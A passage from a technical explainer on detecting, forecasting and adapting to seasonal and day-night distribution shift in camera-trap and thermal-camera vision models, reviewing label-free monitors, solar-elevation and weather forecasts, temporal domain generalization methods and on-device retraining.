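Darkness could easily make both models less accurate at once. If the second model also mistakes a reindeer's outline for a deer, its label matches the wrong answer and doesn't reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues let the program choose $\eta$ from the previous 60 steps, so that it relies less on a second model that performs poorly. But after a sudden switch to infrared, those steps would still come mostly from daylight. Model-made labels also widen the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bound, so a weak second model can even delay the alarm.

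The method suits a camera whose small model has a larger, more accurate counterpart on a server. If the larger model has never been trained on night pictures either, the operator should probably collect true labels instead.

### Estimating errors from confidence

A classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and its confidence is the highest of these. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the pictures to which it gives a confidence of 80%. The operator can then estimate the error rate of $n$ unlabelled pictures as

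$$\hat{R}_{\text{conf}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_y \hat{p}(y\,|\,x_i)$$

where $\hat{p}(y\,|\,x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$ for picture $x_i$. If the average confidence is 93%, the estimated error rate is 7%. This costs nothing and gives an answer straight away, which makes it attractive for spotting a harmful shift early.

A classifier calibrated by day may not be calibrated at night. Training adjusts its confidence to the training pictures, which does not guarantee low confidence on very different ones. For example, a dark picture of a fox may look much like an empty frame, and a model that learned to label empty frames with 99% confidence may label this one "empty" with the same confidence. If the average confidence at night is 93% but only 70% of the answers are right, the error rate estimated from confidence is 7% while the true rate is 30%,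 so an alarm with a limit of 8% does not go off.

Migration can cause the same failure without changing how any animal looks. In the first section's example of deer and reindeer, a calibrated model labels a grey outline "deer" with 75% confidence before the migration. Afterwards, the model is still 75% confident, but it is right about 12% of the time.

Adjusting a model's confidence scores using labelled night pictures can correct the estimate of its accuracy on similar nights. It won't correct the estimate for fog or a new mix of species, so the operator needs fresh labels whenever conditions change in a way the old ones don't cover.

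The monitor that raised no alarm in the noise experiment is a more careful version of this idea. It flags probable errors using a score that needs no labels, such as low confidence, and estimates a lower bound on the error rate from the number of flags. Zhang and colleagues explain that this method assumes that, on average, the share of correct answers the monitor flags does not exceed the share of correct answers it flagged in the original data plus the share of errors it now misses.

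If nightfall makes the model less confident but its answers remain correct, the monitor flags more correct answers, which can violate the assumption and cause a false alarm. If nightfall makes the model confidently wrong, the assumption still holds because the inequality allows for missed errors. But the monitor flags few of the errors, so its lower bound stays low and it may never raise an alarm.

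A model's confidence does contain some information about its errors. In another run of the noise experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the deployed model label the extra pictures and scored errors by how far its probabilities were from the labels. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with step 790 when they used only true labels. But this run also used true labels to correct the model's own labels at every step, and an estimate based only on confidence has no such correction.

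### Watching for disagreement

Several models trained on the same pictures may agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this into a monitor called D3M. Training and storing many complete models would be expensive, so D3M varies only the last layer of one network:

1. During training, the last layer learns a range of plausible scores for each label instead of a single score. The average prediction over this range is the model's normal answer.
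2. Before the model goes into use, the program takes many batches of familiar pictures that were not used for training. For each batch it draws many alternative sets of answers from the range, counts how often each set differs from the normal answers and records the highest share.
3. In use, the program does the same with a new batch of the same size. It raises an alarm if the highest share is in the top 10% of those recorded for familiar batches.

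Suppose that fewer than eight answers differ in nine out of ten familiar batches of 50 pictures. A new batch with twelve differing answers would raise an alarm. The program needs no labels after training and doesn't have to store the training pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two image collections known to reduce the classifiers' accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs that closely imitates CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. The table gives the share of shifts detected from batches of 10, 20 and 50 images.

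| Monitor | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Two-sample test on model outputs | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |

D3M was about as good as Detectron, which needs the training images and further training for every check. Both were far better than the ordinary test at detecting the subtle change in CIFAR-10.1. But D3M was erratic on a small set of heart-disease records, where it detected 69% of shifts from batches of 50, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

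These detection rates are for single batches, but they allow a rough estimate of the delay before an alarm. A quiet camera trap takes seven and a half days to record 50 pictures, so a shift like CIFAR-10.1 would probably trigger an alarm in the first or second week. With a 10% false alarm rate per batch, the same camera would raise about five false alarms a year.

The image tests included only harmful shifts, so they cannot show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test that, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The model's accuracy hardly changed in the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. This is encouraging, but patient records are very different from a camera's first images of snow.

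The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct labelling rule stays the same, which is plausible for nightfall but doubtful for grey outlines after a migration. The proof that disagreement implies more errors also requires disagreement to increase by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$. Here $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for error on the original data, and $\kappa$ is a limit on the total variation distance between old and new images. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Disagreement can't increase by more than 1, so $\kappa$ has to be below 0.5. The proof doesn't apply if the training set contains only day pictures and the new batch only night pictures, because $\kappa$ is then close to 1, but it is better suited to smaller changes such as light fog.

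D3M can also miss harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which the possible models already disagree so much on familiar pictures that a harmful shift doesn't raise the maximum disagreement. D3M then detects the shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however large the batch. Training the original model better makes this less likely.

Confident errors are harder for D3M to detect. All of D3M's alternative answers come from the same network features, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that varying only the last layer makes the answers less diverse. If the features of a fox in the dark are nearly the same as those of an empty frame, most of the alternative answers will also be "empty". D3M will find little disagreement, even if the model misses every fox.

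An operator can still use D3M to decide when to ask for labels. After an alarm, labeling 50 randomly chosen new pictures would give Hoeffding's bound a margin of 17 percentage points. If the measured error rate were 30%, the lower bound would be 13%, which is above the limit of 8%. A measured rate of 15% would not show whether the true rate exceeds the limit. At a camera trap that takes few pictures, collecting those 50 would take another week.

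## Forecasting the change from clock, calendar and weather

The monitors described so far need images taken after the change has begun. A forecast can come earlier because it uses the clock, the calendar and the weather report instead of images.

### The height of the sun

Nightfall is the easiest shift to forecast, because anyone can compute the sun's elevation $h$, its angle above the horizon, for any place and time:

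$$\sin h = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H$$

Here $\varphi$ is the latitude of the camera and $\delta$ is the sun's declination, the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead at noon. $H$ is the hour angle, which is 0° when the sun is highest and grows by 15° an hour. On day $N$ of the year, the declination is roughly

$$\delta \approx -23.44^\circ\,\cos\left(\frac{360^\circ}{365}\,(N+10)\right)$$

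At noon the first formula reduces to $h = 90^\circ - \varphi + \delta$. Aalborg, the site of the harbour camera mentioned earlier, lies at 57.05° north, so its noon sun stands at 9.5° in late December and 56.4° in late June. Setting $h$ to 0° in the first formula gives the time of sunset, and setting it to −6° gives the usual end of dusk.

| Date | Noon elevation | Sunrise to sunset | Sunset to end of dusk |
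|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December | 9.5° | 6 h 24 min | 59 min |
| 20 March | 33.0° | 12 h | 44 min |
| 21 June | 56.4° | 17 h 36 min | 78 min |

Published tables give days 12 to 18 minutes longer than a simple geometric calculation does, because air bends sunlight over the horizon and the tables time sunset by the sun's upper edge.

Clock time is a much poorer predictor of the light, partly because solar noon in Aalborg falls at about 12:20, or 13:20 in summer time, and shifts by up to 15 minutes over the year.

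The operator needs labelled pictures from a few evenings to forecast errors from the sun's elevation. Suppose the pictures show that the error rate passes the tolerated limit when the sun is 4° below the horizon. By the formula, the sun reaches that point at about 16:10 in late December and about 23:00 in late June. The operator can calculate these times years ahead.

This works only if images taken at the same solar elevation are always similar, and weather often makes them differ. The noon sun in Aalborg is only four or five degrees higher in mid-August than in mid-April. But in the weather records that Nikolov and colleagues matched to their harbour video, solar radiation averaged 67 watts per square metre in April and 198 in August. The mean temperature rose from 4.5 °C in April to 16.9 °C in August, and temperature affects thermal images more than light does. July was also colder than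 June in these records, which most people wouldn't expect from the calendar.

### What a weather forecast adds

Forecasts of temperature, cloud and snowfall can supply some of the information that the sun's elevation leaves out. They are useful for several days but lose most of their value after a week or two. A seasonal outlook may suggest that the winter will be milder than usual, but it can't predict which nights it will snow.

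A few days' notice is enough to switch to an existing snow model or to schedule someone to check images by hand, but not to retrain.

Besides a forecast of snow, the operator needs past measurements of how strongly snow affects this particular model.

### Eight months at one harbour

*Seasons in Drift* provides measurements of this kind. Nikolov and colleagues recorded the Aalborg harbour front with a fixed thermal camera and kept a two-minute clip from every half hour, for a total of 298 hours of footage. The clips cover January to August. Each clip is paired with temperature, humidity, rain and wind data from the Danish Meteorological Institute, which reports them every ten minutes.

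They trained six models on images from February and tested them on images from January, April and August. Two models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, detect people. Two are autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so its error roughly measures how unfamiliar an image is. The last two detect unusual events, one by rebuilding the current frame and the other by predicting the next.

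The table gives the detectors' mAP, with a required overlap of 0.5. The rows with March images belong to an update described below.

| Detector | Training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100 from 13 February | 0.801 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 from all of February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5 | the same, plus 100 from March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
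| Faster R-CNN | 100 from 13 February | 0.676 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from all of February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN | the same, plus 100 from March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

Both detectors lost much of their accuracy between January and April. From April to August the scores hardly changed, or rose slightly, even though August was 12 degrees warmer. August's scores should have been much lower than April's if accuracy simply fell as the temperature moved away from February's. April was unusually humid in these recordings, averaging 97%, so its low scores may reflect damp weather as much as the season.

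Nikolov and colleagues conclude that training images from a longer period made all the models more stable. Their results support this for the autoencoders. For both detectors, however, 100 images from the coldest day gave better scores in all three months than 100 images from across February. With so few images, the differences may be due to chance, but they don't show that a wider spread of dates helped the detectors.

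The camera ran from May to September 2020 and again from January to May 2021. The August test images are therefore from the summer before the February training images, and the January images are from the month before. Only the April images were recorded later. This makes little difference if seasons simply repeat, but a forecasting experiment should ideally test on images recorded after the training images.

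### How well weather predicted the errors

Nikolov and colleagues then compared each model's performance with the conditions at the time. For the autoencoders they used the reconstruction error. For the detectors they used the F1 score on images containing people:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ false ones and $FN$ missed people. The next table gives Pearson correlations, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. The values apparently show only the strength of each relation and leave out its direction. An asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

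| Model | Temperature | Humidity | Day or night | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.00* |
| YOLOv5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.05* | 0.01* |

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that a straight-line prediction from temperature would account for, which is 46% for the autoencoder's error but only 7% for YOLOv5's F1 score. Temperature was therefore a fair guide to how strange the images were but a poor one to how well YOLOv5 found people in them.

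For the detectors, whether it was day or night mattered little, and the hour hardly mattered at all. This is not very surprising, because a thermal camera needs no daylight. An ordinary colour camera would almost certainly have given a different result. The hour is also hard to correlate with anything because it jumps back to zero at midnight, but a second measure, which can detect curved relations, found no significant link with the hour for either detector.

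Even the link with temperature is hard to interpret. The test images come from a cold month, a cool month and a warm month, so anything else that differed between those months will look like an effect of temperature. People might wear lighter clothes in August, or stand closer together. A fairer check would compare warm and cold days within the same month.

Nikolov and colleagues also ran a Granger test, which asks whether past values of one quantity improve the prediction of another:

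$$y_t = \sum_i a_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_i b_i\,x_{t-i} + e_t$$

If the coefficients $b_i$ are all zero, the history of $x$ (temperature, for example) doesn't help predict $y$ (the model's score) beyond what the history of $y$ already does. Besides this linear version of the test, there were two based on neural networks. For the autoencoders, temperature and day or night both passed all three versions. The two detectors disagreed. For Faster R-CNN, day or night passed all three versions and temperature passed none, while for YOLOv5, temperature passed one and day or night passed none. Both detectors watched the same harbour, so they would probably have agreed more closely if the test had found a real cause.

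All these calculations used weather that the institute had already measured. An operator who wants a warning three days ahead has to use a forecast instead, and its errors would weaken the correlations further.

### The drift point of 5 March

The study also tried to find the moment at which the February models needed new data. The procedure combined weather, daylight and images:

1. For each February training image, the program recorded the temperature, the humidity, whether it was day or night, and the simple autoencoder's error.
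2. It trained two outlier detectors on these records. An isolation forest splits the records at random and treats those that it can separate with few splits as outliers. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the familiar records and treats anything outside it as an outlier.
3. It ran both detectors on every day of the dataset and looked for the first run of seven consecutive days in which both found many outliers.

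The procedure picked 5 March. Nikolov and colleagues then added training images from the week after that date and retrained the models on February and March together. YOLOv5's score rose from 0.793 to 0.869 on January images, from 0.486 to 0.664 on April images and from 0.483 to 0.611 on August images.

These gains are large, but they don't show that the date was well chosen. The retrained detectors had 200 training images instead of 100, and more images usually help whatever their date. The extra images may explain why the January score rose by almost eight points, since January already resembled February and a shortage of spring images can hardly have been lowering that score.

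A simple control would have shown whether the drift detector was needed. Nikolov and colleagues could have added another 100 images from February, or 100 from a randomly chosen week in March or April. If the random week had done as well, the calendar alone would have been enough to decide when to add images.

It is also unclear whether the procedure gave any warning. If the seven days began on 5 March, the program could not have identified them until 11 March. Someone then had to label the new images, so a retrained detector would have been ready in mid-March at the earliest. There was no accuracy test in March, so the detectors may have exceeded a tolerable error rate before 5 March, or not until April.

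Weather forecasts of temperature and humidity could have provided part of the signal sooner, since the autoencoder's error needs images from after the change. The mean temperature rose from −0.5 °C in February to 3.8 °C in March, and several days ahead a program could have compared the forecast with the range in the training images. But such a program would also react to a mild spell that did not impair the detector.

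### Extrapolating a model to a future date

Retraining after a drift point still means waiting for the new season's images. Temporal domain generalization is meant to avoid this wait by training a model on timestamped past data so that it works in a future period without images from that period.

Many of its methods treat the model as changing over time. For example, a simple thermal detector might report a person wherever a pixel is brighter than a threshold $\theta$. If labelled images show that the best threshold was 100 in January, 110 in February and 120 in March, extending the line gives 130 for April without any April images. A neural network has thousands or millions of such numbers, called parameters, and $\theta(t)$ stands for the whole list at time $t$. The task is to predict $\theta(s)$ for a future date $s$.

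Extrapolating each parameter separately would be hopeless, because they depend on one another and each one is noisy. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, introduced a method called Koodos that first compresses the list. It trains a model for each dated batch of data, and an encoder turns that model's parameters into a short list of numbers, $z$. Koodos then learns a matrix $K$ that describes how the short list changes:

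$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Kz, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z(s) = e^{K(s-t)}\,z(t)$$

A decoder turns $z(s)$ back into a full set of parameters. Koodos trains all these parts together and checks that the extrapolated models classify the past data well. The name comes from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who showed that a complicated motion can follow a simple linear rule when described with suitable quantities.

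The eigenvalues of $K$ have the form $\sigma + i\omega$, where $\omega$ sets how fast a pattern in the model's forecast repeats and $\sigma$ sets whether it grows or fades. A yearly cycle needs $\omega = 2\pi/365$, or about 0.017 per day. If Koodos also learned a $\sigma$ of 0.002 per day, the forecast swing between summer and winter would double within a year.

This kind of error occurred in an experiment with artificial data, two crescents of points that made a full turn every 20 seconds. Cai and colleagues trained on 35 seconds of data and tested on the next 15, where Koodos misclassified 2.8% of the points, compared with 13.5% for a single model trained on all the past data. But when they extrapolated 35 seconds ahead, the predicted parameters left their circular path. They then forced $K$ to have the form $B - B^{\mathsf T}$, which makes every $\sigma$ zero, and the predictions stayed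 stable for 85 seconds.

So someone had to specify in the method that the motion was periodic. That is not much of an obstacle for a camera, since seasons are known to repeat every year. It would make sense to fix the length of the cycle at 365 days as well, because a program that estimated it at 350 days would be about two weeks early after one year and more than six weeks early after three.

A more serious limitation is that Koodos assumes gradual change. That is reasonable for leaf fall and the slow warming of a harbour front, but not for the nightly switch to infrared or the first heavy snow. Using separate models for day and night would remove the daily jump.

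### Separating slow cycles from noise

The parameters that fit one month's images best also depend on chance, for example on a few foggy days or an odd selection of animals. FreKoo, from Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, tries to extrapolate the regular part of the motion and leave out the rest. It applies a Fourier transform to the sequence of parameters:

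$$\Theta_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/T}$$

The size of $\Theta_k$ measures how strongly the parameters follow a pattern that repeats $k$ times over the record. FreKoo extrapolates only the strongest patterns, using a matrix like the one in Koodos. During training, it penalizes sudden jumps in the remainder.

To test long cycles, Yu and colleagues made the crescents swing back and forth over 37 steps, with 18 steps to a full cycle. They trained each method on the first 36 steps, nearly two cycles, and tested it on the last. FreKoo clearly beat Koodos and two older methods. A camera with a yearly cycle would need almost two years of labelled images to match that training data, and the test covered only one step ahead.

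FreKoo also needs evenly spaced data. Its successor, from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, accepts any dates and writes the short list as a sum of waves that may grow or fade:

$$z(t) = \mathrm{Re}\left(\sum_{k} a_k\, e^{(\sigma_k + i\omega_k)\,t}\right)$$

The program learns which waves are slow and lasting, extends only those into the future, and holds the others at their last observed value. A penalty discourages the lasting waves from growing. The authors prove that if none of them grow, the error in extrapolating them increases at most in proportion to the length of the forecast.

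Forcing every $\sigma_k$ to zero, which had helped Koodos over long periods, raised FreKoo++'s error on the rotating crescents from 1.3% to 9.7%. The results may differ because this test forecast a shorter period, where a close fit to recent data matters more than stability. Operators might therefore want different settings for forecasting a month ahead and three years ahead.

### Which benchmarks contain seasons

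The published results provide little evidence about outdoor cameras, because few of the datasets contain images and fewer include seasonal change. FreKoo's only image benchmark consists of handwritten digits that rotate by 15° each period. Koodos and FreKoo++ have three image benchmarks in common. The first two rows below give error rates, and the third gives the mean absolute error in estimated wind intensity.

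| Images | What changes | One model on all past data | Koodos | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Artificial rotation | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| School yearbook portraits, 1930–2013 | Fashion and photography | 8.6% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Satellite images of tropical cyclones, 2014–2016 | Season, and the individual storm | 18.7 | 16.4 | 16.0 |

Only the cyclone images involve real seasons. They come from the western Pacific, and each of the 72 storms counts as a separate period. The models trained on the first 50 storms and estimated the wind in the remaining 22. FreKoo++ reduced the error by 14% compared with a single model trained on all the past storms. CIDA, an older method that takes the date as an input, had an error of 17.0. It achieved more than half of that reduction without extrapolating any parameters.

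Real seasons also appear in a benchmark without images, a record of electricity demand divided into 30 two-week periods. After training on the first 29 periods, FreKoo misclassified 9.2% of the examples in the last one, compared with 10.1% for FreKoo++ and 23.0% for a single model trained on all the earlier data. This is the best evidence that such methods can exploit a seasonal pattern. But the record is little more than a year long, and the methods forecast only the next two weeks.

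On all three image benchmarks, a model trained only on the latest period did worse than one trained on the whole past, and it misclassified 74.2% of the rotating digits. The latest-period model also had far less training data, so the age of the data was not the only difference. Still, even an operator who never uses these methods is probably making a mistake by throwing away last year's images to keep the training set fresh.

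Parameter extrapolation would also be difficult to apply to a modern detector because of the detector's size. The network for the yearbook portraits has about 160,000 parameters, and the first layer of FreKoo++'s encoder connects each of them to 1,024 units, which takes roughly 170 million connections. A small YOLOv5 detector has about seven million parameters, so the same design would need about seven billion connections in that layer alone. Extrapolating only the detector's last layer would take fewer connections, but the earlier layers would then have to work in every season without adjustment.

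### Why one year is not enough

A record shorter than a year can easily be misleading. Suppose that the best threshold for the simple thermal detector follows a yearly cycle, from 100 in January to 160 in July and back. A program with data only from January to June finds a steady rise, and a straight line fitted to those months predicts 226 for December, when the right value is 104.

A full year of data avoids this mistake but still cannot separate a cycle from a trend. Let $\theta(t)$ be the best threshold on each day of the year, and choose any yearly trend $b$ whatsoever. Now define

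$$s(t) = \theta(t) - b\,t$$

for that year, with $t$ in years, and let $s$ repeat every year from then on. The sum $s(t) + b\,t$ fits the observed year perfectly for every choice of $b$. For the same date next year it predicts $\theta(t) + b$, so the data are compatible with any forecast at all.

A Fourier transform doesn't solve the problem, because a method that picks out strong slow patterns will find an apparent yearly cycle in data that contain only a trend. In a 12-month record, a steady rise of one unit a month produces a strength of 23.2 at one cycle a year, 12.0 at two cycles and 8.5 at three.

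With a second year of data, the operator can estimate $b$ from the difference between one January and the next. The estimate is rough because the two winters will have had different weather. If the best threshold rises from 100 to 106, the cause may be an ageing sensor or a milder January. Several more years of data would average out the differences in weather.

An operator with one year of images should probably assume that $b$ is zero and expect next January to resemble the last. Season-matched references rely on the same assumption. It is a sensible starting point for trees and sunlight, but not for a lens that is slowly getting dirty.

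The Aalborg recordings cover less than a full year, with nothing from October to December. May is the only month that could appear twice, so the recordings can show that a detector trained on February data does badly in April, but not whether it would recover the following February.

### What stays open within a known season

Even a perfectly known seasonal cycle leaves much of the error rate unexplained. If $R$ is the error rate on a given night, its variance splits into two parts:

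$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\,|\,\text{date, hour}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\,|\,\text{date, hour})\big]$$

A forecast based on clock and calendar can predict only the first part. Suppose a model gets 4% of pictures wrong on dry January nights and 16% on snowy ones, and half the nights are snowy. The forecast would then be a 10% error rate for every January night, which matches the average but is 6 percentage points too high on dry nights and 6 too low on snowy ones.

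A weather forecast reduces the second part but does not remove it. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, the expected error rate is 13.6% after a forecast of snow and 6.4% after a forecast of a dry night. With a tolerated limit of 8%, the operator would act only when snow is forecast. But one in five nights forecast as dry would be snowy, with an error rate twice the limit. The operator would do better to weigh the chance of exceeding the limit, 20% after a dry forecast, against the drawbacks of acting unnecessarily.

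Such forecasts need a table of past error rates by hour and weather, and few operators have enough labelled images to fill one. The harbour study tested its detectors on 100 images a month, or about four for each hour of the day. A formula with a few coefficients needs less data. The operator could, for example, fit

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 S$$

to past pictures that the model got right or wrong, where $r$ is the predicted error rate, $h$ the sun's elevation, $T$ the air temperature and $S$ is 1 when snow is lying and 0 otherwise. Entering tomorrow's sun and weather would then give an estimated error rate for each hour.

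Each camera would need its own coefficients. In the thermal recordings of parked vehicles described earlier, the hours at which a vehicle disappeared depended on whether grass or trees stood behind it, so a formula fitted to one camera could be badly wrong for another a few metres away. The formula would also miss changes not caused by the sun or the weather. Nikolov and colleagues show harbour scenes crowded with people and vehicles, and the formula could not predict the day on which a lorry would park in front of the camera.

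## Preparing and updating models

An operator who knows that snow or darkness is coming can collect winter pictures, install a lamp or train a night model, but must do so before the images change. Retraining on the new images can begin only after the change, and the model makes extra mistakes in the meantime.

### Pictures from every hour and season

Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020), in *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, describe a system that mainly separates pictures with animals from empty ones. The pictures come from motion-triggered cameras aimed at small water fountains at eight sites in Texas. When they trained on a random selection of pictures, their networks responded to the background and to shadows on the ground, and detected animals in many empty scenes. They then sampled the empty daytime pictures from three-minute slots across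 the day, so that the training set showed each site's full range of shadows. This greatly reduced the false detections.

Their cameras ran for one week in each of May, June and July, so this selection covers the hours of the day but not the seasons. Jeon and colleagues provide some evidence about seasons from eight camera traps with more than a year of records. They updated a model month by month, stopped at a chosen point and measured its accuracy on all later data. Accuracy was 76.2% with no updates, 73.1% after updates from the first quarter of the record, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters.

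A quarter of such a record may cover little more than one season, and a model trained on that quarter alone did slightly worse than one with no local training. Wider coverage seems to help in the later figures, but each figure was measured on a different set of remaining months, and the last months may have been easier.

If the operator has no animal pictures from the coming season or from the night, a program can make some. Besides repainting day pictures as night pictures, it can paste animals onto real night backgrounds, which a fixed camera collects even when no animal appears. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar and Guan, 2024) tested this at 27 places in the Serengeti. Pasting animals at random positions gave an accuracy of 82.9%. Keeping each animal where it had stood in its original picture raised this to 84.0%,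 and adding groups of herd animals raised it to 85.7%. Pasting each species onto backgrounds from the hours when it is active raised it to 86.9%.

An animal cut from one photograph and pasted onto a new background keeps its original lighting and coat. A deer from a summer photograph still has its summer coat when pasted onto snow, so this method prepares a model better for new backgrounds than for seasonal changes in coat.

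### Lighting the scene

An infrared flash can make night pictures easier to classify than day pictures. In the Texas pictures, the flash washes out much of the background, so empty scenes look alike across nights and sites. Moallem and colleagues' night network was more accurate than their day network (98% compared with 94%), even though they trained it on fewer pictures (736 compared with 1,846).

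This is the opposite of the result for road pictures, probably because each fountain is only about three metres from its camera. The light reaching an object falls with the square of its distance from the lamp, so an animal 30 metres away receives a hundredth of the light it would at three metres. A lamp therefore works well at a fountain or a gate but poorly on a wide street.

### A day model and a night model

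Moallem and colleagues used separate day and night networks of the same design. A program chooses between them by hue, which is near zero in infrared pictures because they are grey. It switches to the night network at the first infrared picture, so the change does not have to be predicted.

The pair's reported overall accuracy is 96%, compared with 91% for a single network trained on both kinds of picture. The 96% appears to be the unweighted average of the two networks' scores. The pair was right on 94% of all 1,539 test pictures, so its advantage may be nearer three percentage points than five. The pair also has twice as many parameters as the single network, and a larger single network might have done as well. But a small camera needs to run only one of the pair at a time, which helps where computing power is scarce.

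The colour rule works only if the camera switches to its infrared lamp at night. If a street camera stays in colour under street lights, the rule would send its night pictures to the day network, which was not trained on any. Using the sun's elevation or the mode reported by the camera would avoid this.

Switching models by season is harder because autumn does not become winter at a single moment. Snow may lie for two days and melt, so the switch to a snow model should depend on a weather report or a check of the image background rather than on the date.

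### Passing doubtful images to a larger model

A prediction cascade needs no decision about which condition applies. A small specialised model looks at each picture first, and the program consults a larger, more general model only if the small one is not confident enough. If the small model takes a time $c_1$ per picture, the large one takes $c_2$, and the program passes on a share $q$ of the pictures, the average time is

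$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Suppose the small model takes 10 milliseconds per picture and the large one takes 200. If the program sends 10% of pictures to the large model by day and 80% at night, the average time per picture rises from 30 milliseconds by day to 170 at night. If it sends more than 95%, the cascade takes longer on average than using the large model alone.

Rivas and colleagues therefore consider cascades suitable for short changes but not for lasting ones. During a foggy morning, the large model processes the difficult images, and the small one resumes when the fog clears. But if the small model was not trained on winter images, the program keeps running it for months without getting reliable results.

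A city would also need enough computing power for the evening. In the example, the number of pictures sent to the large models rises eightfold at dusk, at about the same time for every camera.

Cascades have the same weakness as other methods based on confidence. If the small model confidently labels a dark fox "empty", the larger model never receives the picture. Raising the required confidence at sunset would catch some of these errors. Sending every night picture to the large model would catch more, but would require more computation.

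### Comparing today's background with the training pictures

At the Texas fountains, plants grow and people move rocks, buckets and the fountains themselves. Moallem and colleagues trained their networks on pictures from July 2017 and tested them on pictures from 2019. The figures in brackets are the changes they report, in percentage points.

| Test in 2019 | Day pictures | Night pictures |
|---|---|---|
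| Animal pictures recognised | 81.4% (−5.4) | 94.8% (−4.2) |
| Empty pictures recognised | 77.7% (−19.8) | 95.8% (−0.1) |

The day network did much worse on empty pictures, while the night network's performance on them hardly changed, presumably because the flash hides most of the background. The day network's decline matters because most pictures are empty. If 70 of 1,000 daytime pictures contain animals, roughly the share in the labelled collection, the original network would detect 61 of them and mislabel 37 empty scenes as animals. The 2019 figures imply 57 correct detections and 207 false ones.

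To decide when the day network needs retraining, the system averages all of a site's pictures between sunrise and sunset. Passing animals and moving shadows largely disappear from this mean image, while new bushes and displaced rocks remain. The program compares it with the mean image of each day in the training set, using 25 overlapping regions. For each region it computes

$$s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C}$$

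where $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two images' pixel values, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations and $C$ is a small constant. The result is close to the ordinary correlation, so it is near 1 when both images show the same shapes, even if one is darker.

If the standard deviation of the 25 values exceeds 0.1 in every comparison with a training day, the system adds pictures from the new day to the training set and retrains the network. Moallem and colleagues chose this threshold after looking through 602 pairs of mean images.

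They show the procedure on two days. One day in July 2017 differed from its closest training day by only 0.03, so the system did not retrain the network. A day in July 2019 differed from all eight training days by more than 0.1. The old network recognised 67% of that day's animal pictures and 60% of its empty ones, and the retrained network recognised every picture of both kinds. But the retrained network had learned from pictures taken on that same day, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would do on the next. Two days are also too few to show how often the trigger raises false alarms or misses a harmful change.

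The formula may miss snow, because the standard deviation measures only how unevenly the scene has changed. If snow alters every region equally, all 25 values could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and their standard deviation would still be zero. The cameras recorded only in early summer, so this problem would not have appeared. Adding a limit on the average of the values would solve it.

Training either network took 50 minutes or less on a consumer graphics card, but someone has to label the new pictures first. The mean image is also complete only at sunset, so the old network has to work on the changed scene for a whole day. This delay is short enough to keep up with plant growth but not with an overnight snowfall.

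### WildFiT: updating on the camera itself

Rastikerdar and Guan designed WildFiT for camera traps without a network connection. It runs on a small computer at the camera and makes training pictures by pasting animals onto recent backgrounds. The program labels each picture with the animal it pasted, so nobody has to label them by hand.

An update after a background change works as follows:

1. The program compares each new empty picture with a stored one from within an hour of the same time of day and the nearest available date.
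2. If a statistical test finds a difference with a p-value below 0.05, it stores the new background.
3. After a two-day wait, it pastes animals onto the stored backgrounds and checks how many the classifier recognises.
4. If accuracy on these test pictures has fallen below its level after the last update, the program retrains part of the classifier.

A second trigger detects changes in the mix of species. After every 100 answers, the program compares the species it has reported with those reported before the last update. It then uses the classifier's known score for each species to estimate how the change affects accuracy. Because this trigger depends on the classifier's own answers, the program could falsely detect a migration if the classifier starts to confuse two species.

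Checking accuracy before retraining is a sensible way to ignore harmless changes, but it works only if images of animals pasted onto backgrounds are about as hard to recognize as real ones. A sharp cut-out on a foggy background could be easy to recognize even when real animals in fog are hard to see.

Rastikerdar and Guan tested WildFiT on two collections from the Serengeti and one from Enonkishu, all at locations that were not in the original training set. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

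| Training for the new place | Serengeti 1 | Serengeti 4 | Enonkishu |
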